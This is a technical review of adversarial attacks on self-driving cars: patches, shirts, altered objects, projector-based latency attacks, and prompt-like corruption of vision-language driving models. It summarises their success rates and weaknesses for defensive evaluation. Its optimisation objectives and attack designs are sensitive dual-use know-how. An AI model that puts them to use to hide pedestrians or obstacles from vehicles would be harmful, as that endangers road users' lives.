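| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average, while either change alone raised it by only 20 to 28 points. The average success rate rose from 55% to 73% of frames over all distances, and from 31% to 69% within the range that matters for braking.

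An attack's average success rate is a poor predictor of violations. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 averaged 62%, lower than the original attack on YOLO v2, but at 35 mph the car drove past the sign every time. At that speed, the car has to brake about 20 m from the sign, and the attack hid the sign in at least 93% of frames at that distance and beyond. The tracker therefore had almost no chance of getting four detections in a row.

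At 25 mph, the car could wait until it was about 10 m from the sign before braking, so it usually detected the sign in time. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in only 4% of frames between 15 and 10 m from the sign and caused no violations. The 10% in the table comes from an extra change that made the pattern smoother.

The finding that published attacks cause no violations depends on hard braking, which was about 6 m/s² in the main tests. When Wang and colleagues reduced this to 3.4 m/s², a more comfortable rate, violations occurred in 20 to 50% of runs at 35 mph even with the original attack on YOLO v5, depending on the tracker's settings. Braking at this rate from 35 mph takes 36 m, and at that distance YOLO v5 often misses an ordinary sign. The comparison did not include runs with an ordinary sign, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations.

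### Hiding a pedestrian from the simulated car

Wang and colleagues also simulated drives towards a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern. They filmed the pedestrian on a real road but added the pattern to the video digitally. The original T-shirt attack led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and their redesigned version raised this to 82%.

| Detector | Speed | Collisions, original pattern | Collisions, redesigned pattern |
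|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 / 30 / 35 mph | 20% / 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% / 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 / 30 / 35 mph | 0% / 50% / 80% | 50% / 100% / 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 / 30 / 35 mph | 0% / 10% / 60% | 70% / 80% / 90% |

There is no result for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the comparison with stop signs is only weak evidence that pedestrians are easier to hide. The published stop-sign attacks caused no collisions or violations under the same braking, but YOLO v2 already had trouble detecting an unaltered stop sign in time at 30 mph and may have had the same trouble with pedestrians. The increase from the original pattern to the redesigned one is better evidence, because the detector and the pedestrian were the same in both.

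In these runs the pedestrian was in view throughout the approach. If someone wearing the shirt instead steps out 20 m ahead of a car at 30 mph, the camera captures only about seven frames before the car has to brake. If frames are independent and the patterns succeed at their YOLO v5 rates for 15 to 20 m, Apollo's tracker would confirm the pedestrian within those seven frames about 34% of the time with the original pattern and 1% of the time with the redesigned one. The original pattern would delay braking in most cases, even though it succeeded in only 37% of frames at this distance.

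### Which errors reach the brakes

The tracker is one of several places where an error can disappear. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers and drew a diagram for each type of attack, tracing the error from the sensor to the car's movement, with conditions at each step. A camera patch that hides an object leads to a collision only if it works reliably from frame to frame, the object is close enough to matter, and no other sensor corrects the camera. They count an error as reliable only if it occurs in at least 90% of frames.

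The tracker's memory helps protect against hiding attacks, but it can also make appearing attacks last longer. An attacker only has to cause enough detections for the tracker to confirm a false object, which the tracker then keeps through the frames in which the attack fails. If the object seems to be moving, the prediction software may extend its path into the car's lane and make the car brake for something that was never near it.

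Two experts drew each diagram independently and then settled their differences, so the diagrams record expert judgement, not how often an attack succeeds. They also leave out end-to-end driving models. For modular cars, they show sensor fusion as the main obstacle to hiding an object from the camera, because a printed pattern does not change the object's shape, which lidar can still measure.

### A cone that neither camera nor lidar detects

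*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacked both sensors at once by changing an object's shape. Fusion relies on at least one sensor being right. Changing the shape alters both the pattern of light and shadow in the camera image and the points from which the lidar's laser pulses return, so one object can fool both sensors.

Cao and colleagues started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the points on its surface slightly until the detection software no longer reported it. They had to calculate how each change affected both sensors. This was difficult for lidar because driving software usually groups the laser points into small cells and passes on only summaries, such as the average height in each cell. As the surface moves, a point jumps from one cell to the next, so there is no gradient for the optimisation to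 follow. They replaced the jump with a smooth approximation. They also kept the changes small enough that the cone merely looked worn or damaged.

The tests covered three kinds of object in 100 recorded driving scenes each, using the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware.AI. More than 91% of the attacks succeeded for every combination of object and software. When the car approached from different positions and angles, the average success rate was over 95%.

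In simulated drives, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal cone, which shows that it could avoid such an object. A hundred runs are much stronger evidence than ten per setting. But the runs all used one version of Apollo in one simulator, so they don't show how often another car would crash.

The physical tests covered only parts of the system. Cao and colleagues 3D-printed the objects and drove a car with a lidar sensor towards one. The lidar software missed it in 107 of 108 frames. They tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up, where both missed the object at 85 to 90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. If the positions where it was detected are close together, the tracker could still collect several detections in a row as the car passes through them, so clustering would help the car here, unlike with the stop sign.

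The attack also required full knowledge of the fusion software. Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer it, or target a car with open-source software. When they designed the object for one fusion system and tried it on another, the average success rate fell to about 75%. An attacker would also need camera and lidar recordings of the target road.

Many cars have a separate emergency braking system that uses radar or ultrasonic sensors, which this attack was not designed to fool. Cao and colleagues doubted that these systems would reliably prevent the crash, citing a study from 2021 or earlier in which such systems in popular cars failed to avoid 60% of crashes. They added that even a successful emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision.

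The experiment is one of the few to hide an actual obstacle from a whole driving system. The cone stood still in plain view, and the attack worked from far enough away that the tracker apparently never stored it. If the same object fell from a lorry just ahead, the sensors would have even less time to detect it.

### Slowing the car's perception down

An attacker can also slow the software down so that it reports a pedestrian too late. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call such methods latency attacks in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. In a camera system, the attacker usually creates many false objects, which the software then spends time sorting through.

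Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, is an obvious target for attacks that slow a detector because it compares boxes with one another, and n boxes form up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs. One digital attack described by Gu and colleagues raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, which raised the number of possible pairs from about 5,000 to 180 million. Total processing time rose only from 15 to 41 ms, because a graphics processor makes many comparisons at once. At 30 mph, a car travels 0.35 m in the extra 26 ms. The detector also lost 82% of the real objects it had previously found, which would be far more dangerous than the delay.

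*Overload* (2023) describes an attack that raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible, anywhere in the image. The attack increased the processing time for a single image up to tenfold. But many detectors limit how many boxes they pass to the tracker, which keeps out most of the extra ones.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) got around the limit on boxes per frame by attacking the tracker's memory. A tracker compares each new detection with every object it has stored. By making false objects appear in different parts of the image in turn, an attacker can add new ones before the tracker drops the old ones. If the detector passes on up to 300 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps each object for 30 frames, the memory can in principle grow towards 9,000 objects.

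Ma and colleagues measured the delays on several graphics cards and trackers. The table gives their results for YOLO v5 with SORT, a simple tracker, on an RTX 2080 Ti. The last two columns are calculations for a car at 30 mph, with a normal total delay of 0.3 s and a pedestrian who appears 20 m ahead.

| Attack | Processing time per frame | Distance travelled in that time | Speed when the car hits the pedestrian |
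|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 21 ms | 0.3 m | stops in time |
| Phantom Sponges, an earlier attack | 199 ms | 2.7 m | 4.1 m/s |
| Overload | 411 ms | 5.5 m | 7.1 m/s |
| SlowTrack | 1,082 ms | 14.5 m | 12.6 m/s |

With the longest delay, the car hits the pedestrian at almost its original 13.4 m/s. The delay may be even longer if the pedestrian appears while the software is processing an earlier frame, which it may have to finish first.

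To estimate the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues added measured delays to Apollo in a simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car approached a junction with a stop sign. They ran each combination of scenario, tracker and attack ten times. SlowTrack led to crashes in 95% of runs on average, Overload in 41% and Phantom Sponges in 20%. Without an attack, there were no crashes.

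Longer delays did not always lead to more crashes, however. With the BoT-SORT tracker, Overload increased the processing time to 3.2 s and caused crashes in half the runs. With the ByteTrack tracker, SlowTrack increased it to only 0.6 s but caused crashes in 80 to 90%. Ma and colleagues measured these times on videos of pedestrians, and the delays they added in the simulator may have been different. The simulation shows that a long delay can cause a crash, but it gives no reliable crash rate for a particular delay.

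### From altered pixels to a projector

These attacks changed the image digitally. Ma and colleagues also tried confining the changes to a patch, which worked about as well on the recorded images, but they did not determine whether any version would work on a real road. This would be difficult because the attacker has to produce hundreds of false objects. Many of the digital patterns cover the whole image, including the sky, and a printed patch would have to be very large or very close to the camera.

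A year later, much the same team used a projector to cast changing patterns onto surfaces around the car, which made the detector find false objects there (*SlowPerception*; Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They needed to know the detector's internals but not the tracker's. In physical tests with several systems and computers, the attack delayed perception by an average of 2.5 s, during which a car at 30 mph travels 34 m. In simulators, it caused a collision or a traffic violation in 97% of cases on average, whereas earlier delay attacks caused none under physical conditions.

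The attacker would have to carry the projector on a nearby vehicle or a drone and keep it pointed at suitable surfaces. Like other projector attacks, this one needs darkness, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that the car has to rely mainly on its camera. Darkness is also when a car most needs extra time to find a pedestrian. The experiment measured the delay physically and the crashes in simulation, so nobody has yet shown the complete attack on a moving car.

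### How much delay is realistic

Monteuuis and colleagues found much smaller effects in *Latency NMS Attacks*. They tested four published attacks on duplicate removal (NMS), including Overload and Phantom Sponges, and concluded that "in their current form, NMS latency attacks are just fantasy." According to Gu and colleagues' survey, the tests covered 15 YOLO models and seven kinds of hardware. An attack designed for one model did not work on another version or size of YOLO. Patterns meant to work on any image failed on images from a different collection, even if both collections showed road scenes. Three defences each removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes in the output.

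Gu and colleagues accept much of this but point out two weaknesses. Monteuuis and colleagues did not time every attack on every device. They measured how long duplicate removal took with different numbers of artificial boxes, then calculated whether an attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 ms. An attack could not do this on a graphics processor, but on an ordinary processor it could delay YOLO v5 by as much as 2 s. The delay for YOLO v8 was less than 500 ms because the newer model passes fewer boxes to duplicate removal.

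The other weakness is in one of the defences, which limits the number of boxes after duplicate removal. Reducing that limit from 300 to 10 makes the output look normal, but by then the software has already done the extra work. The limit does reduce the tracker's work in each frame, but it doesn't fully protect the tracker's memory, which can still fill up over many frames.

A delay within the time limit can also be harmful. At 30 mph, an extra 500 ms adds 6.7 m to the stopping distance. In the example with the pedestrian 20 m ahead, the car would hit them at 8.3 m/s instead of stopping a metre away. A limit of 500 ms might be acceptable for following another car at a safe distance, but it is too long for a hazard that has just appeared.

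Some newer detectors no longer remove duplicates in a separate step. They have a fixed number of places for possible objects and do the same amount of work however many they find. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked three of them, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The detectors' own processing time stayed within 1% of normal, but they passed false objects to the tracker, which slowed it down.

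Changes of at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps increased the total time for detection and tracking with ByteTrack by 9 to 47%. This added a few milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels less than 0.15 m. No frame missed the 33 ms deadline, which is the time available at 30 frames a second. The delays became severe only with changes of up to 32 steps, which are much easier to notice. The worst combination took 13.5 times as long as normal and missed every deadline.

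Even then, 99% of frames took about 112 ms or less, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.5 m. That delay is far shorter than the second or more that Ma and colleagues measured, even though the attack was digital and Gu and colleagues knew the detector's internals. Gu and colleagues' detectors produced fewer false objects, and their pattern had to work on new images instead of being computed for each one. These figures do not include the extra delay that could build up if a car lets unprocessed frames accumulate.

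Limiting the number of objects that enter the tracker would reduce the delay further, but the software would then have to choose which objects to ignore. In the tests with RT-DETR, a limit of 10 almost removed the slowdown but also discarded 58% of the detections in ordinary scenes. With YOLO26, which reports fewer objects, the same limit discarded only 5%. Such a limit usually keeps the detections with the highest confidence scores. A pedestrian still half hidden behind a parked van tends to have a low score, so many false objects with higher scores could push the pedestrian off the list.

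## Simulated drives with end-to-end and language-based driving models

To hide a pedestrian from a modular car, an attacker has to keep the pedestrian off the list of objects that the planner uses. An end-to-end driving model may have no such list. A single network turns the camera images into a path, without a tracker to confirm an object or keep it in memory. The model can respond to a pedestrian in the first frame, but if it misses them, there may be nothing outside the network to correct the mistake.

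### From image to path

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of an end-to-end driving model. The network combines camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command into one set of internal values, from which it predicts waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next. A conventional controller then calculates the steering and acceleration.

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish end-to-end models made of specialised parts from vision-language-action models, which use one large network to turn the image into a path. Many vision-language-action models can also explain their choices in words. A related type, the vision-language model, describes the scene and recommends an action such as braking.

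In a modular car, an engineer or a safety program can check whether the object list contains a pedestrian. An end-to-end model may spread that information over thousands of internal values. A language-based model's written description is easier to check, but it comes from the same network and image. If the description leaves out the pedestrian, an action based on it will probably ignore them too.

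### A patch on a bus shelter

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models in the simulator CARLA. Dolphins answers in free text, and OmniDrive adds three-dimensional coordinates to its text. LeapVAD first identifies critical objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, and then selects an action.

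In the main scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing. A patch of one square metre fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter. It becomes visible from about 30 m away, and at 10 m it takes up only 5 to 7% of the image's width. In a second scenario, a car travels along a motorway at 85 km/h, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

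The researchers estimated the gradient from the models' answers, using about 6,000 queries per patch. Because each answer is text, they needed a way to measure how close it was to the answer they wanted. They used another network to turn both texts into vectors and minimised

L = 1 − (e · e*)/(‖e‖ ‖e*‖)

Here the vectors e and e* represent the model's answer and the target answer. The loss is 0 if they point in the same direction. At the crosswalk, the target answer was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, so the patch promoted both a false description and a dangerous action.

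| Model | Unsafe actions without patch | With patch, crosswalk | With patch, motorway | With patch, both scenarios | Answers mentioning the pedestrian, without and with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 92.3%, 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 89.7%, 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 94.6%, 48.2% |

Under attack, Dolphins wrote fluent descriptions of a clear road that left out the pedestrian. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in nearly half of the frames, but recommended the unsafe action, accelerating, in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating in at least 16.6% of them.

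Fernandez and colleagues counted a pedestrian as detected if the answer contained a word such as "pedestrian", "person" or "crossing". This is a crude measure, because "no person ahead" would count as a detection, and "crossing" might refer to the road markings.

The researchers took 8 to 12 frames from each approach, half a second apart, and the longest unbroken run of unsafe answers averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or three to four seconds. They conclude that requiring the same answer on three to five frames would not stop the attack. That may be true for a model run twice a second, but a camera running at 20 frames a second records nine more frames between each pair of samples, and the experiment did not test those. It is also unclear how LeapVAD's run on the motorway could average 7.8 frames, since a car at a steady 85 km/h passes a billboard 80 m away in 3.4 s, enough for only seven samples.

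Whether the car would hit the pedestrian depends mostly on the last 10 m. At 30 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car stops in 8.3 m. It can therefore still stop if the model recovers 10 m from the pedestrian, but if the model recovers at 5 m, the car hits them at 6.3 m/s, or faster if it has followed the advice to accelerate. The attack was strongest between 25 and 10 m, where it succeeded against OmniDrive in 82 to 91% of frames. From 7.5 to 3 m, its success rate against LeapVAD was 45 to 62.5%. A large language model may also take much longer than 0.3 s to answer. With a total delay of 0.9 s, the car needs 13.3 m to stop, so the model would have to recover by that distance, which is within the range where the attack was strongest.

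An occasional correct answer would not be enough to stop the car either, because stopping from 30 km/h takes 1.4 s of firm braking, or about three answers at half-second intervals. If the model recommends braking in one answer and then accelerating again, the car slows briefly and drives on. A tracker would keep the pedestrian in memory between answers.

Fernandez and colleagues call their tests closed-loop, but they scored recommended actions and do not report collisions, so their rates of 73.5 to 76.0% are not crash rates. The tests covered one simulated town and one camera. They compared the patch with normal scenes but give no results for an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern in the same place, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from optimising the patch.

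### Changing the choice between paths

Some end-to-end planners choose from a fixed set of possible paths. The network scores each path based on the camera images, and the car follows the path with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked four such planners. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 paths and refines them before scoring. The other three, all versions of GTRS, choose among 4,096 to 16,384 paths.

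Suppose stopping behind a van scores 4.1 and driving on scores 3.9. If an attack lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by the same amount, driving on scores higher by 0.1. The car then switches to a completely different path, even though the scores have barely changed. The attack can therefore work without hiding the van from the network.

Picking the highest score is an abrupt choice that gives the attacker no useful gradient. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replaced it with a weighted average of all the paths while computing the attack:

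τ̂ = Σᵥ wᵥτᵥ, where wᵥ = exp(βℓᵥ)/Σᵤ exp(βℓᵤ)

Each τᵥ is a path, and a larger β gives more weight to the highest-scoring paths. The attack changes the image so that the average path goes further forward, swerves more or changes speed more abruptly. Removing the reward for going forward reduced collisions more than removing either of the other two rewards.

They first changed every pixel of the front camera's image by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, with a new pattern for each scene. Collision rates rose from between 1 and 11% to between 26 and 51%. This attack requires access to the camera feed. For a version closer to something an attacker could print, they digitally pasted a patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 m ahead. On one recorded drive, or log, they report 100% success against all four planners. Over half of the benchmark's test logs, the effect was much smaller:

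| Planner | Collisions in one log, without and with patch | Collisions in half the test logs: no patch | Random pattern | Attack patch | "Success" in half the test logs, random pattern and attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7%, 33.3% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 45%, 69% |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3%, 25.0% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55%, 61% |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7%, 25.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 48%, 51% |
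| GTRS-Dense | 8.3%, 33.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 42%, 52% |

The 100% success rate is not very informative, because any fall in the driving score counted as a success. The success rates over many logs are all multiples of 1/67, which suggests that each log counted as one trial. If so, the rate for a single log can only be 0 or 100%. A random pattern also achieved 100% against two of the planners, but caused no additional collisions for one of them. The collision rates for the single log are all multiples of 1/12, so they probably come from 12 scenes, in which the attack added between one and three collisions.

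The wider test is better evidence. DiffusionDrive had ten times as many collisions with the attack patch as without it, and the random pattern accounts for little of the increase. For GTRS-DP, the increase was only 1.4 percentage points. Even these results came from tests that favoured the attacker, who knew the planner's internals and computed a separate patch for each log from the same scenes used to test it.

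The benchmark, NAVSIM, also does not produce new camera images as the car moves. The planner chooses a path from one set of images, and the software calculates where that path leads. A real car would plan again from new images a fraction of a second later, and might correct the mistake or repeat it.

GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense predict collisions as part of the scoring. These predictions are a limited safety check because they use the same internal values as the rest of the score, so a changed image can corrupt both. GTRS-Dense still had the lowest collision rate under the attack that changed every pixel, at 26%. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a geometric check between the chosen path and the controls. This check would need reliable information about where objects are, and an attacker might fool it too if that information came from the same camera network.

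### Transfer between architectures

An attacker at the roadside is unlikely to know which model an approaching car uses. For the three vision-language models, this may matter little. In a companion study, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch for each model and tried it on the other two. They divided the success rate on the new model by the rate on the original:

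T = ASR(new model)/ASR(original model)

At the crosswalk, the patches succeeded in 72 to 84% of frames on the models they were computed for and in 58 to 72% on the others. Across both scenarios, the study reports that the patches kept 73 to 91% of their effect when transferred, but it seems to understate one case. The patch computed for LeapVAD succeeded in 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive. The formula divides the second rate by the first, which gives a transfer rate of 101%. The study gives 85%, apparently because it divided by the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch.

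Each result comes from only five approaches, and frames from the same approach resemble one another. The researchers attribute 77 to 82% of the vulnerability to the part of each model that processes the image. Attacks transferred better between the models they describe as having similar image encoders. When the researchers combined the models' answers, the attack still succeeded in 58 to 64% of cases, probably because the models tend to make the same mistake.

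The path-scoring planners gave the opposite result. Patterns that Bouzidi and colleagues computed for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on GTRS, and patterns computed for GTRS had almost no effect on DiffusionDrive. A small part of the effect carried over between versions of GTRS, which share an image network. A pattern computed for GTRS-DP lowered that planner's driving score from 0.87 to 0.09 and GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78.

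The two studies tested different kinds of attack. The planner attacks added faint changes to the whole image, and DiffusionDrive and GTRS shrink that image to different sizes, which can destroy such fine patterns. The shelter patch is a large, visible object that survives resizing. It may also be that any strange picture on the shelter distracts all three language models, so that the patch would seem to transfer even if its exact pattern mattered little. Testing a random pattern would show whether this is the case.

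Zeng and colleagues report that their purely digital attack transfers well to both vision-language-action models and end-to-end models with specialised parts, even when the changes are nearly invisible. The attack makes a Transformer, a type of network common to both, produce internal values for the road area that differ as much as possible from the normal ones. The attacker needs gradients from the target's Transformer, or from a similar network if the attack relies on transfer, but doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the model.

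### Explanations that do not match the path

A supervisor might catch a driving model's mistakes by reading the reasons it gives before it acts, if those reasons are closely linked to its driving. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested how close this link is in Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, two vision-language-action models from NVIDIA. They left the camera images unchanged and corrupted the text instructions with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, as a faulty speech-recognition system might.

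In closed-loop simulation, the models received one randomly corrupted instruction at each step, with no search for the most harmful version. The car's position deviated significantly more than in a clean drive in 72% of 50 scenes for Alpamayo1 and 48% for Alpamayo1.5. The content of the stated reasons changed in 48 to 62% of scenes for Alpamayo1 and 40 to 44% for Alpamayo1.5, depending on which part of the explanation the researchers examined.

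These success rates may partly reflect chance, because the simulator does not reproduce a drive exactly. An attack counted as successful if the excess deviation was large enough over any sufficiently long stretch of the drive, and subtracting the deviation of one clean drive does not remove all the randomness. The effect on safety was also much smaller than one would expect from the success rates. Alpamayo1 had about three or four more collisions in the 50 scenes.

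Changes in Alpamayo1's reasons were only weakly related to changes in its path. In a separate test on 195 recorded scenes, Teymoorianfard and colleagues tried up to 100 corrupted versions of each instruction. They changed the model's reasons in 84% of scenes, but changed its path by more than the threshold in only 34%. The collision rate fell by 0.9 percentage points when they succeeded in changing the reasons and rose by 5.8 points when they succeeded in changing the path.

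An explanation such as "slow down for the vehicle ahead" is therefore poor evidence that the car will slow down, and a wrong explanation does not always lead to dangerous driving. Comparing the planned path with independently measured positions of nearby objects would be more useful to a supervisor than reading the explanation.

Long explanations can also delay the car. In the test on recorded scenes, at least one corrupted version made Alpamayo1's reasoning at least twice as long in 25% of scenes, and computing time rose in proportion to the length. An attacker who can only put a patch on a wall cannot corrupt the text this way. A patch might conceivably lengthen the reasoning through the image, but the study did not test that.

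### A vehicle that seems to drift

A tracker suppresses brief errors but can make a smooth, gradual error more convincing. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern for the side of a vehicle. As a self-driving car approaches, its changing viewing angle causes the pattern to shift the detector's box a little further in each frame, so a parked vehicle can seem to be pulling out.

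If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the sideways shifts in three successive frames, the attacker maximises

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − λ[(d₂ − d₁ − s)² + (d₃ − d₂ − s)²]

The first part rewards large shifts. The second, with weight λ, penalises steps that differ from a chosen size s, so that the movement looks steady. In one scene, the shifts were 0.42, 0.77 and 1.16 m. The software predicted that the vehicle would pass within 0.05 m of the car's planned path, and the car gave up overtaking.

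That scene was much more favourable to the attacker than most. When Ju and colleagues tested the patterns on new scenes, the average shifts were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m. These shifts still caused hard braking, defined as at least 3 m/s², in 55% of cases with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and 62% with another. The highest rate they report, 87.5%, corresponds to seven of eight scenes with a van, and they had computed the pattern for those same eight scenes.

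The attack depended on both large shifts and steady movement. Without the reward for large shifts, the final shift against one detector fell from 0.68 m to 0.12 m, and hard braking with the first set of software fell from 58% to 16% of cases. Without the penalty for uneven steps, the final shift was still 0.51 m, but hard braking fell to 27%. The tracking and prediction software evidently treated the steady error as real movement.

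The tests added the pattern digitally to nuScenes recordings and used modular software instead of an end-to-end model. The attacker knew the detector's internals. On a different detector, the best pattern shifted the box by only 0.13 m. The attack also makes the car brake for a nonexistent danger. To hide a real hazard, it would have to make a vehicle that is pulling out seem stationary. Ju and colleagues did not try this, and it might be harder to cancel out a vehicle's real movement than to make a stationary vehicle seem to move.

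### Fragile models or missing safeguards

End-to-end models may well be easier to attack. A single patch can affect a model's description, its action and any built-in collision prediction, because all of them depend on the same internal values. A small change in scores can make the model choose a different path, and many models reuse the same few image networks. A model that treats each frame separately also lacks the memory that protected Wang and colleagues' simulated car from published stop-sign attacks.

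But the success rates do not show that end-to-end cars would crash more often. The strongest of those stop-sign attacks fooled its detector about as often as the shelter patch fooled the language models, yet the complete modular car still stopped. The language models' figures likewise describe one component's output. Modular cars did fail when researchers designed attacks for the whole system, as with the redesigned stop signs and Cao and colleagues' altered cone.

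Repeated decisions do not necessarily protect an end-to-end model either. Sun and colleagues mounted a screen on the back of an attacker's vehicle, which drove ahead of the target car and changed the picture in response to the target's movements. In CARLA, this diverted the car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack did not hide hazards, but it shows that an attacker can keep influencing a model over many new images and decisions.

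None of these studies compares a modular and an end-to-end car in the same scene, with the same patch and the same emergency braking, so there is only weak evidence that end-to-end models are inherently more fragile. Researchers have clearly tested them with fewer safeguards, however. Bouzidi and colleagues' planners had no separate check on the chosen path, and Fernandez and colleagues evaluated the language models' advice without any backup system. At the simulated crosswalk, the shelter patch might not have affected a separate braking system that did not use the camera. With a total delay of 0.3 s, that system would have had to detect the pedestrian at least 8.3 m away.

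## Tests on cars and driver-assistance products

A test on a production car includes the manufacturer's own trackers, extra sensors and backup systems, so it avoids many of the guesses a simulation requires. But most manufacturers keep their software secret, so researchers have to compute their patterns on other networks and rely on them transferring to the car's. Often they can observe only which sign appears on the dashboard. Most tests on unmodified production cars have therefore used traffic signs. Tests with obstacles have mostly used OpenPilot, a driver-assistance package whose code is public. All of these systems assist a driver, who is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

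### Hiding signs from production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues reported the first successful attack on a production car's sign reader. They generated about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, displayed them on a television and filmed them from various angles. About 100 fooled a second network from more than 90% of the angles, and the researchers printed some of these. On a test track, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The 40% rate applies only to signs that had already passed this strict selection. The researchers counted an attack as failed if the car ignored the sign, so they did not test whether a sign could be hidden.

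Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks much more broadly. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading US brands. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they tested.

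Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that had already hidden printed signs from networks other than the one used to compute the attack. One was Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack, and another had reportedly worked against a production car. None of the code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks. On the original target networks, the rebuilt versions came close to the published success rates or exceeded them. Wang and colleagues computed each attack on two networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph sign.

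The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away. The attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before a stop sign but just after a speed-limit sign. Not every car could read both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern:

| Car | Patterns that hid the stop sign | Patterns that hid the 25 mph sign | Does the car store a sign after it disappears? |
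|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | cannot read it | no |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3 | cannot read it | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | cannot read it | 0 of 6 | yes |

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the same attacks were transferred to unfamiliar networks. The attack that had previously fooled a production car failed every time in these tests. One of the two successful patterns came from the sticker attack, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three attacks, at 18.9%. Weak results on research networks therefore do not guarantee that a particular car is safe.

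Three runs are too few to draw a conclusion about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to production cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. They count all sales of the five brands, which assumes that every model of a brand has the same sign-recognition system.

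The low speed probably also helped the cars recognise the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 s to cover 50 m, and a camera running at 20 frames a second records about 450 frames. At 30 mph, the car takes 3.7 s and the camera records about 75. If a car needs to recognise the sign only once, it has six times as many chances at the lower speed.

### A memory that lasts until the car has passed

Three of the four cars needed to recognise the sign only once. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. In every run, C2 continued to display the stop sign until it had passed the spot, and C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit once they had passed it. C1 never retained the stop sign, even for 20 seconds.

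This memory is tied to a place, unlike a tracker's short-term memory, and the car clears it only after driving past that place. The memory did not come from a stored map, because the researchers had put up the signs temporarily on a roof.

Suppose there are n moments during the approach at which the car could recognise a sign and store it, and the attack succeeds at each of them with probability p. A hiding attack has to succeed at all n moments, because a single recognition is enough for the car to store the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. If the moments are independent of one another, the probabilities of success are

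P(hiding) = pⁿ

P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 20, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in 12% of approaches, while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 88%.

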